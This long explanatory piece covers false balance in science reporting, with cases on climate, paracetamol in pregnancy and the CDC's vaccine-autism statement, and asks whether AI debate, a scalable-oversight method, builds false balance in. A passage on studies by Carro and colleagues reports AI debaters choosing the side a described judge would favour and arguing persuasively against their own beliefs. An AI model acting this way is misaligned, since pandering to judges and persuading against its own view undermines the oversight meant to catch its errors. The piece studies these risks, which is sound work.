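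The handbook also advises scientists to decline public debates on established science, and to issue a statement if the organisers go ahead. Refusing does not always stop the debate. When Rupert Read declined, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire found another guest.

### Agreement as a substitute for evidence

Telling people that experts agree does not explain why they agree. The psychologist Adam Corner, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress*, was unimpressed by "pointing to a row of nodding scientists" and thought communicators should accept that the whole subject is political.

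Cook and colleagues argue that relying on experts is sensible because nobody has time to become an expert on everything. They support this with Condorcet's jury theorem. If people in a group choose independently between two answers, and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

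However, scientists do not decide independently. They read the same papers and often use the same data. If 100 scientists copied one colleague who is right 60% of the time, their unanimous verdict would also be right 60% of the time. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when scientists reached it using separate data or different methods. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether that happened, which is a good reason for a reporter to include the main evidence too.

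### When expert opinion changes

Minority views are sometimes right. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, when most doctors blamed stress and excess acid. Trials later showed that antibiotics could cure ulcers, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. But dissenters who turn out to be right are remembered more often than those who turn out to be wrong, so the famous cases make dissent look more reliable than it is.

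Later evidence can also weaken a warning that once had respectable support. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen or Tylenol. Between 2014 and 2021, several studies found more autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) among children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. In September 2021, 91 scientists called for precaution, and other researchers objected. A story giving both views equal space would have been fairly accurate then.

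Those studies are hard to interpret because the fever or pain that leads women to take paracetamol might itself affect the child, and families also differ genetically. A Swedish study published in 2024 accounted for much of this by comparing siblings. Among nearly 2.5 million children, 1.42% of those exposed to paracetamol before birth had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. When the researchers compared children of the same mother, the difference disappeared. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis in the two groups and is 1 when they are equal, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). A Japanese study of more than 200,000 children reached the same conclusion.

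The Swedish result is strong, but the study's records probably counted many exposed children as unexposed, which would make a real effect harder to detect. They show only about 7.5% of the children as exposed, while Ben Saad and colleagues say more than half of pregnant women worldwide take paracetamol.

### The paracetamol announcement

On 22 September 2025, the US government announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would add a warning about autism to paracetamol (acetaminophen) labels, and told pregnant women to avoid the drug. The White House released a document headed "FACT: Evidence Suggests Link between Acetaminophen, Autism". In its own, much milder notice that day, the FDA acknowledged that many studies had found an association, but also that others had not and that nobody had established a causal relationship.

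Specialist bodies responded within a day or so. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists said the two best studies had found no significant association. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine called the evidence that paracetamol causes autism or ADHD "simply inconclusive", and warned that untreated fever and pain in pregnancy carry significant risks. The European Medicines Agency saw no new evidence that would change its advice.

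Some reporters weighed the government's claim against this opinion instead of leaving the two side by side. Journalists at *Nature* interviewed several specialists, none of whom thought the evidence showed that paracetamol causes autism. One of them, Helen Tager-Flusberg of Boston University, explained that better-controlled studies were less likely to find even a small risk. Readers learn more from that explanation than from the verdict alone, because it gives them a reason to trust some studies over others.

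CIDRAP's *New poll*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, called the link between paracetamol and autism "unsupported" without attributing the judgment to anyone. The word is defensible if the claim is that paracetamol causes autism, but too strong if the claim is only that some studies found an association. "Unproven, and contradicted by the largest study" would have been more precise.

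### The CDC's statement on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's website stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. In the new text, the CDC called that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out a link, and it accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported one. Groups including the Coalition of Autism Scientists and the Autism Science Foundation objected, according to The Transmitter. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the CDC revised the page in July 2026 but kept its claim that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based.

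The 1998 *Lancet* paper that started the scare over vaccines and autism reported on a series of cases, and the journal retracted it 12 years later. According to *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors*, no credible evidence for a link has appeared since, and numerous studies have found no link. Still, in a 2019 Gallup survey, 10% of US adults believed that vaccines cause autism and 46% did not know.

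Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, led the 2026 experiment, published in *Science*, that compared the two statements. Nautilus describes only the groups that read a statement, but CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the 2,989 participants included a third group that read neither. The experiment can therefore show whether the old wording reassured people, the new wording alarmed them, or both.

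Both of the CDC's statements seem to have changed readers' views. According to MON JRNL's *The CDC's New Messaging May Be Damaging Trust in Vaccines, Study Says* (2026), readers of the old statement were less likely than people who read nothing to think that vaccines cause harm, while readers of the new one were slightly more likely to. The old statement also raised trust in the CDC, and the new one lowered it. Readers of the new statement were less willing to get a recommended vaccine than readers of the old one. CIDRAP reports that the new wording had similar effects regardless of participants' politics.

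Readers of the new statement also agreed more with arguments typical of science denial. One was that authorities should say vaccines do not cause autism only after ruling out every possible link for every child. Another was that health authorities and drug companies are hiding evidence of serious risks. But both arguments closely resemble the new CDC text, so some participants may have believed what they had just read without becoming more receptive to science denial in general.

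The loss of trust may not explain the lower willingness to get vaccinated either. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, researchers raised trust in science among some of their roughly 1,700 participants, and those people were slightly less inclined to get vaccinated than the rest. But that experiment concerned trust in science generally, not trust in one agency.

Nobody in Böhm's experiment read two opposing views, and the CDC's new statement added an accusation as well as doubt. The results suggest that quoting the statement without comment could mislead readers, but they don't show how readers would react to a story that set the CDC against its critics. The researchers don't object to discussing uncertainty, but they recommend keeping it in proportion to the whole body of evidence (University of Copenhagen, *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine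 scepticism*, 2026).

### Reporting on an agency that has left the consensus

Healthbeat's *Can Americans still trust the CDC?* (2025) describes a dilemma for outside health experts. They can tell the public to stop trusting the CDC altogether. That message is clear and keeps the agency's political leaders from using its scientific authority as cover. Or they can try to preserve trust so the agency can recover later, but people may then believe its false statements in the meantime.

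In a June 2026 poll, 50% of U.S. adults trusted the CDC's public health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier (Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*). In November 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 adults whose advice on vaccine safety they would be more likely to accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association disagreed. Thirty-five percent chose the association, 16% chose the CDC, and about half chose neither.

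Reporters can judge one statement at a time, so they do not have to solve the experts' dilemma. The CDC's counts of measles cases may still be sound even though its statement about autism is not. In *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, Seitz and Armour (2026) covered the president's order to change childhood vaccinations, which he blamed for a rise in autism. They reported that research by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence of a link. Readers can check whether the research has produced such evidence, but they have to take the word "baseless" in the headline on trust.

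### When is a two-sided story accurate?

A reporter can start by writing down the exact claim in dispute. "Humans are warming the planet", "warming will be severe" and "the government should tax carbon" need different evidence, and the third also depends on what people value. This step alone often shows that a story needs two sides on the policy but not on the science.

The relevant experts on a claim are the people who study it. Cook and colleagues report that agreement on human-caused warming rises with expertise in climate science, which is why campaigners who want to show disagreement turn to people with other qualifications. A large number of signatures can also mislead. The 31,000 people who signed the Global Warming Petition are only about 0.3% of Americans with science degrees. Reporters should choose experts by what they study rather than what they conclude, or the consensus will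 be true by definition.

Independent bodies are a check on any single agency. When the CDC changed its position without new evidence and professional bodies did not follow, the most likely explanation was a change within the CDC rather than in the science. Agreement among several bodies adds little, though, if they all rely on the same study.

Finally, the reporter can ask what evidence the dissenters have. Published data that other specialists take seriously deserve space even if few experts are persuaded yet. A demand that scientists rule out every possible risk does not deserve space, because no amount of research could satisfy it.

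| Claim | Experts and independent bodies | Case for the minority view | Accurate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing global warming | Nearly all agree | Very few papers | State the consensus |
| How much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, in 2013 | No agreed best estimate | Published studies with differing results | Report the competing estimates |
| Vaccines cause autism | Reject it, apart from the CDC since 2025 | A retracted paper and a demand for total proof | State the consensus and report the CDC's change as news |
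| Paracetamol in pregnancy may cause autism, in 2021 | Divided over precaution | Published associations with known weaknesses | Give both sides |
| The same claim, since the sibling studies | Mostly doubtful, with some calling the evidence inconclusive | Associations that disappear between siblings | Say where the evidence points and what is still uncertain |

These tests leave room for a minority that turns out to be right. Marshall and Warren had few supporters at first, but they had a bacterium that other doctors could look for and a treatment they could try. A reporter who only counted experts would have missed the story. Asking about the pair's evidence too would have given the reporter good reason to cover it, and to add that most specialists were not yet convinced.

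## Does a symmetric debate between two AI systems have false balance built in?

An AI debate gives two opposing answers equal space whatever the evidence, so it resembles a falsely balanced report. It doesn't have to mislead people in the same way, because the judge can know that the rules require a second side, and each debater can attack the other's errors. How much this helps depends on whether defending a false answer is harder than exposing it.

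### How an AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers, but people may miss a subtle flaw in an answer they barely understand. A second system, rewarded for winning the argument, would have a reason to point the flaw out. The game has five steps:

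1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be identical.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example the system that said "the most useful true thing".
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

A trained system can stop after the second step and simply give its answer, so its users would never have to read a debate.

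In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues changed the rules to let judges ask questions and steer the discussion. They dropped an earlier rule that judges must vote against any debater caught lying.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used the procedure with members of the public as judges. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over a claim about COVID-19, one assigned to call it true and the other false, and both could cite published sources. In each of three rounds, both debaters spoke before the judge could question them. Judges gave their answer and their confidence in it before and after the debate. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time.

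Debate relies on an assumption, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks how many are below 500. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above it, so the liar has to overstate at least one of them to reach 170. The opponent picks a half with an overstated count and asks the same question about it. After about ten steps, the two disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that without understanding the rest.

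In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, debate lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy, because real systems do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% without that commitment. However, neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas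 a debater can misdescribe a study.

### How it compares with a falsely balanced report

| Feature | Falsely balanced report | AI debate with assigned sides |
|---|---|---|
| Room for each side | Roughly equal | Equal by rule |
| Advocates | Often one per side | One per side |
| Number of experts on each side | Usually missing | Missing unless a debater mentions it |
| Why the second side appears | The audience has to guess | The rules require it, and the judge can know this |
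| Replies to the other side | Few or none | Several rounds |
| Questions from the audience | None | Allowed in some versions |

A judge who knows that the researchers assigned the positions has no reason to take the second side as a sign that experts disagree, because the debate would have two sides whatever experts thought. The second side may influence the judge anyway. Koehler told his participants how he had chosen the opposing comments, and the comments still influenced them.

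The most useful difference between an AI debate and balanced news coverage is probably that the side with the evidence always gets to reply. Rebuttal was the best remedy in the mock television debates about vaccines. But the other side also gets to reply, and a fluent reply to a sound argument can make a settled question look open.

The largest gap in the format is that it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. A judge can fill it by asking both debaters how many experts agree with them, and a debater who gives a false figure risks being corrected by the opponent. But a judge who doesn't suspect that nearly all the experts are on one side may not think to ask.

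### What should a listener who is 97% sure do?

Suppose a listener is 97% sure that humans are warming the planet and then hears two AI systems argue for and against it equally well. (This is the listener's own confidence, which need not match the share of scientists who agree.) Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

odds after the debate = odds before × (chance of such a debate if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

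The listener starts with odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. If a draw is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio in brackets is 1, so the listener should stay at 97%.

A listener who instead treats the draw as an even split and averages it with their earlier confidence ends up at (97 + 50) ÷ 2 = 73.5%. Bayes' rule would justify a fall that large only if a draw were about 12 times as likely when the claim is false. A smaller fall, to about 92%, can be reasonable for someone who expected the true side to win easily and so thinks a draw is three times as likely when the claim is false. Real audiences may not average this crudely, judging by the small drop in perceived consensus after the balanced climate article.

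If one side argues better, the listener's response should depend on how often the side that is right argues better. The table assumes that this rate is the same whichever side is right.

| How often the true side argues better | Confidence in the expert view if its advocate argues better | Confidence in the expert view if the opponent argues better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 97% |
| 60% | 98% | 96% |
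| 80% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 63% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 25% |

The listener should change sides only if the true side argues better more than 97% of the time, because the debate has to be more reliable than the belief it overturns. A judge who ignores expert opinion and sides with the better speaker will often be wrong on questions that experts have settled.

### Why skilled advocates could make things worse

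In a newspaper story, a dissenter's weak credentials can hint to readers that most experts disagree. Most specialists are on one side, so the other may have to rely on someone from a different field, and van Antwerpen and colleagues found that readers trust such dissenters less. A debate between two copies of the same AI model removes this hint. Both copies are equally fluent and have the same information, so the minority position gets a better case than most of its human supporters could make.

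Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be evenly matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. If they are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie, equal skill does no harm, because the debater with the false position runs out of good answers and the judge can see this despite the equal turns. Otherwise, equal skill leaves the judge with two good arguments and no way to choose between them.

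The bet looks riskier for climate change than for prime numbers. A debate about the climate may narrow to how researchers adjusted a temperature record, which a member of the public cannot check. The judge then has to decide whom to trust, and knowing the expert consensus would have helped.

Scientific agreement also often rests on many separate lines of evidence, while a debate follows one. Under the original rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so a contrarian could win by discrediting one poor study even if dozens of good ones support the same conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also suggest having one debater summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary,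 but they are not sure that this works when the evidence does not combine in a simple way.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) reports a broader objection from Sarah Stein Lubrano, who thinks it is false to assume that stronger arguments will naturally reveal the truth when two sides debate. She is criticizing political debate, where speakers can dodge damaging questions, but an AI system trained to win debates could learn to do the same.

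Experiments give the bet some support. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. All the debaters were more persuasive when assigned the correct answer, and stronger debaters made the judges slightly more accurate. But on questions where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. On those questions, the correct side's advantage also did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

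Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy on specific questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%. More than half of the 16-point gain could have come from people losing confidence in wrong answers without learning which answer was right. Pushing people toward an even split looks like progress when they start out mostly wrong, but it would do harm on a question such as whether humans are warming the planet, where most people already accept the experts' answer.

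### Letting debaters choose their side

The original proposal does not require the debaters to give opposing answers. Irving and colleagues let them choose what to defend, and hoped that training would lead both to tell the truth. If it did, both would defend the experts' answer on a settled question and compete to explain it best, so there would be no false balance.

Most researchers assign the debaters opposite sides to test whether the judge can spot the wrong one. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also had to instruct the debaters to keep to their assigned sides, because developers train these models to be truthful and the two might otherwise have moved toward the same answer. Researchers therefore partly have to enforce the symmetry in such experiments.

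Kenton and colleagues studied a version called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model itself would give and the other has to oppose it. The model's own answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it was wrong, judges noticed much more often than when a single AI system argued for its own answer unopposed. When it was right, judges did somewhat worse than in the unopposed setup, because the other debater was arguing against a correct answer.

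However, Kenton and colleagues reused the debates with assigned sides for this comparison, picking out the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own. The judges had seen ordinary symmetric debates, so the results do not show how people would react if they knew that one debater had chosen its side. Kenton and colleagues left for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely. There, two copies of one model would probably agree most of the time, and a judge should count their agreement as little more than one opinion.

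Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that freedom to choose also creates a risk. They put moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its prior belief. They discarded every question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145.

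Before a debate, models chose a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with their prior belief. They often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when given no description. A debater that expected the judge to distrust vaccines might therefore choose to argue against them, even on a factual question. If both debaters could choose, the judge might hear only the false side, which would be worse than false balance. Hiding the judge's opinions from the debaters, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 study, should reduce this risk.

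An AI judge with instructions to be objective decided the debates. Models won more often when they argued for their own prior belief, as one would expect if sincere arguments have an advantage. But the judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, even though the debaters changed, so it probably had views of its own. If AI models tend to share opinions, the debaters may have won with their own beliefs because the judge already agreed. The questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether the truth had an advantage.

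When another AI model compared single arguments outside the debates, it rated those that went against a model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples. This is worrying because it suggests that readers may not notice when an AI system is arguing for something it would otherwise reject.

Equal turns may not give equal influence either. In debates where the second speaker could reply to the first within the same round, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between this format and one where both debaters speak at the same time, so the order may matter only for some judges or questions.

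### Telling the judge about expert opinion

Another way to make the debate less symmetric is to open it with a neutral statement of what most experts think. The debaters would keep their equal turns, but the judge would start with roughly the right odds. Rahman and colleagues did not test such a statement, and neither did Carro and colleagues in the five conditions of their 2026 experiment with people.

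It would be hard to test, because on a settled question the statement gives away the answer, so better accuracy would not show that the debate had helped. Researchers would need to include questions on which most experts were once wrong, such as the cause of stomach ulcers, and see whether a good argument could still change the judge's mind. The statement would also not help with the questions Irving and colleagues had in mind, whose answers no human expert knows.

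A forewarning would avoid this problem because it does not indicate which side is right. It could explain that the rules always produce two sides, so the presence of an opponent is not evidence of how many experts agree. A general warning about false balance helped viewers of the mock television debates somewhat. Neither team tried one with an AI debate, although it would be easy to show it to a random half of the judges. The test should include questions on which experts really are divided. Outnumbering the dissenter, for example with five AI advocates against one, looks less promising because it made no reliable difference in the television debates.

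### What AI developers' rules say about balance

The published rules for AI assistants are closer to weight-of-evidence reporting than to AI debate. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. Where there are several significant views, it should describe them fairly and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

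The same passage includes an instruction to give the strongest arguments for each position. These two instructions can conflict, because a short, excellent argument for a fringe view may persuade more people than its length would suggest. An assistant that says how few experts hold the view, and why the rest reject the argument, would follow both instructions with less risk of this.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists "balanced perspectives on controversial topics" as something its Claude models should provide by default. The item leaves open whether a topic counts as controversial when experts agree about it but the public does not. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this default off, and Anthropic's example is a service that provides one-sided arguments for debate practice.

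An AI debate with assigned sides needs a similar exception, since each debater has to argue for only one side. OpenAI also lets its models play a role without imposing an objective point of view, which would probably cover a debater. A developer could therefore follow either company's rules and still show the public a claim about vaccines and its denial at equal length, without saying which one the evidence supports.

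## What did people believe after AI systems debated COVID-19 and climate claims?

People who judged COVID-19 claims after an AI debate were right 70% of the time, up from 63% before it. A single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer left accuracy almost unchanged. People were most accurate when they heard only the correct side. The result supports using debate when nobody knows which adviser to trust, but supports it much less when experts have already settled the question.

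### The judges and the claims

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. All 68 judged claims in consultancy sessions, and 51 later judged debates. Each format produced 448 usable sessions, averaging about 11 minutes.

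The selection rules required claims hard enough that a non-expert would find both "true" and "false" believable even after careful thought, with nothing in the wording to give the answer away. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Others were that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and that talking releases droplets that can hang in the air for 8 to 14 minutes.

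Each AI system received web pages to cite for the answer it had to defend. Accurate pages were easy to find, but finding pages that supported the false answers often took targeted searches of unreliable sites. Someone searching the web alone might have noticed how scarce those pages were and reached the right conclusion. The judges saw only the arguments and citations, so, like readers of a falsely balanced report, they couldn't see how little support the false answers had.

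### Accuracy and confidence

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the session | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after the session | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score before | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Brier score after | 0.231 | 0.335 |

Debate raised the number of correct answers from 283 to 314 out of 448, while consultancy lowered it from 275 to 269. The final gap between the two formats was 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if each session is treated as independent. The real margin is probably wider, because each judge took part in several sessions.

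The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored slightly worse than 0.25 before the debates and slightly better afterwards. Consultancy made their scores considerably worse, mainly because they were often very confident in wrong answers.

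These scores combine judges who began with the right answer and those who began with the wrong one. A debate could improve the average while making some judges who were right less confident, which is one of the harms critics attribute to false balance. Separate figures for judges who started and finished with the right answer would show whether this happened.

### How often did a debate talk people out of the right answer?

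The closest measure of that harm is how often judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They did so in 8.6% of their debate sessions (20 of 232) and 22.9% of their consultancy sessions (52 of 227).

Both percentages include sessions in which the judge started out wrong and so couldn't switch away from the right answer. If mainstream judges began about as accurate as the whole group, roughly one in seven of those who started out right switched after a debate, compared with more than one in three after a consultancy. Some people also change their answers when asked the same question twice. No group answered twice without hearing arguments, so the debates may have caused fewer than 20 of these switches.

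Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate, because the adviser in consultancy argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Splitting the consultancy sessions by whether the adviser was right gives a comparison much like the one Dixon and Clarke made with vaccine articles. The figures for one side alone are calculated from the study's published results.

| What the judges had heard | Share who gave the right answer |
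|---|---|
| The correct side only | About 84% |
| Both sides, in a debate | 70% |
| Nothing yet | 61–63% |
| The wrong side only | About 37% |

Accuracy rose from about 63% before a debate to 70% after it, so the correct side had an advantage even though both debaters were copies of the same model and had equal room to argue. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' conjecture that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

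But adding the false side to the true one lowered accuracy by about 14 points. On these figures, a broadcaster who knows that vaccines do not cause autism would leave the audience better informed by presenting only the correct side. Accuracy was 33 points higher when people heard both sides than when they heard only the wrong one, which matters when the audience would otherwise have heard only from a bad adviser.

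### When does debate beat a single adviser?

These figures also show how reliable a single adviser must be to do better than a debate. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, the judges' expected accuracy is:

accuracy with one adviser = 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

This equals the 70.1% that judges achieved after debates when *p* is 0.331 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.70.

| How often the adviser is right | Judges' accuracy with that adviser | Judges' accuracy after a debate |
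|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |
| 95% | 82% | 70% |

So debate beats a single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for this break-even point is about 58% to 83%, assuming the sessions are independent.

The calculation assumes that judges would respond to a reliable adviser as they did to one that was wrong half the time. They would probably learn to trust a reliable adviser more, but that would hardly change the break-even point. If judges always repeated the adviser's answer, their accuracy would equal the adviser's, and they would again do better with the adviser than with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time.

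Many AI models would meet that standard on ordinary questions, as the one Kenton and colleagues tested did. On a famous question such as whether vaccines cause autism, a current model that answers honestly should do even better. But a developer who wants to supervise a new AI system can't assume that it is honest, or that it is right about things people can't check. An adviser that is right 90% of the time overall may also be wrong much more often on the hardest questions.

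### Was the comparison fair?

Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average than the original group, and they had already practised on several claims.

The debate judges' first answers were only 1.8 points more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, so they do not seem to have known much more about COVID-19. But if they were more careful, they may have gained more from any exchange of arguments. Comparing the 51 judges' debate results with their own earlier consultancy results would remove the effect of choosing the better participants, but not the effect of practice. Assigning people to a format at random would remove both.

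This weakens the comparison between formats more than the before-and-after comparison of debate judges, because the rise from 63% to 70% happened among the same people within the same sessions. The break-even calculation depends on both formats. If ordinary judges would do worse than 70% after a debate, a single adviser could be less reliable than the calculation suggests and still do better than debate.

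### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptics, the difference between the two formats was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 220 sessions in each format.

The study also doesn't establish that debate works better for mainstream judges. It estimated how much the format changed the effect of prior beliefs, using a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers from the same person and for experience with AI tools. The estimated change was not significant (*p* = 0.13), and its confidence interval ranged from no difference to a large one.

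After consultancy, mainstream judges were, if anything, less accurate than sceptics. Their odds of answering correctly were 0.70 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.10. After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate. This is surprising, since people who accept the mainstream view of COVID-19 would be expected to start with an advantage. Probably few of the claims depended directly on the beliefs that separated the groups, since someone can trust vaccines without knowing, for example, whether men produce more antibodies than women.

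### Would it work on settled science?

The judges in this study started out right only slightly more often than chance, so a debate had a lot of room to improve their accuracy. On many settled questions, much of the public already accepts the experts' answer, so there are more people whom a debate could move from the right answer to a wrong one.

The table gives a rough calculation of how much judges' initial accuracy could matter. It assumes that 14% of judges who start with the right answer switch to the wrong one, as estimated above. For overall accuracy to reach 70%, about 42% of those who start with the wrong answer must then switch to the right one. The table applies these two rates to groups with different initial accuracy.

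| Share right before a debate | Share right after it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 63% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 97% | 85% |

At these rates, debate would make people less accurate on any question that more than about 75% of them already answer correctly. The losses in the bottom rows are probably overestimates, because people are usually surer of familiar facts and less willing to give them up. The 14% also comes only from mainstream judges. Still, debate that helps people judge obscure claims could make them less accurate on well-known ones, even if the correct side always has the same advantage. A study of hard claims cannot rule this out, but the experiment could easily be repeated with claims that nine in ten people get right.

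The judges also never estimated how many experts agreed with each claim. They answered true or false, rated their confidence and explained their decision. A debate might persuade someone that hydroxychloroquine does not work but still leave them thinking that doctors are split on it. The balanced climate article that Cook and colleagues tested had a similarly uneven effect. A question about expert agreement before and after each debate would have shown whether this happened.

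Finally, the debaters were copies of GPT-4o, an old model now. Newer models argue better, but they would do so on both sides, and it is unclear which side would benefit more. GPT-4o's style of arguing is one reason to think debates could improve. When two AI models classified the arguments, they agreed that debaters had presented conflicting evidence on 67% of the claims, but found a category covering inconsistencies and fallacies on only 7% or 8%. Debaters might help the judge more if they explained what was wrong with their opponent's reasoning more often, instead of offering rival citations.

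### Climate claims

The published version of the study also includes human judges on climate claims. Across the two topics, judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The gap for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the gap for climate change was presumably about 4. A 4-point gap would be within the margin of error in an experiment the size of the COVID-19 one.

People's opinions about climate change may be more political and harder to shift than their opinions about COVID-19, which would explain a smaller benefit. The climate claims may also have been easier or harder to judge. Either way, the climate result is weak evidence that debate works better than consultancy, and it doesn't suggest that debate works worse.

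### AI judges in the role of people

Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. Some of the models played individual participants in the human study, with instructions that gave the participant's age, politics, religion and answers about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after a COVID-19 debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o with no assigned role | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o in a person's role, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
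| GPT-4o in a person's role, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Telling the debaters about the judge made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring because, in the earlier experiment on moral dilemmas, models that could choose a side often picked the one they predicted the judge would favour. Here the researchers assigned the sides, so debaters could adapt their arguments to the judge, but those assigned the correct answer could not abandon it.

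A model playing a vaccine sceptic still has information from its training that a real sceptic may lack. The models gave the same answer as the people they imitated after 66% of debates. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The imitation therefore captured little of what led particular people to wrong answers, and the models' answers are a poor guide to how the public would react.

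### Newer experiments with people

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues avoid two of these problems. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, and each of the 507 participants judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice. The topics included mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules) and the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

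The researchers tested people on the claim they had just read about, and also had some participants read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about a related one. For example, someone who learned from a debate about American policy that supersonic airliners had existed might then judge a claim about a crash in 2000 more accurately. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carries over to related subjects, but the rise was far from statistically significant.

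Combining several people's answers seemed to improve accuracy, which rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when some votes in a group counted more than others. This was the best result for people in any of the formats. Newspapers and broadcasters have no equivalent, since each reader or viewer usually decides alone.

More worryingly, when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those in a minority with the right answer switched more often than those in a minority with the wrong one. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. Carro and colleagues conclude that wrong positions may be more persuasive under symmetric conditions, contrary to what Irving and colleagues assumed. But the pattern reversed in panels of more varied judges, and it concerns what judges said to one another rather than what the debaters said to them.

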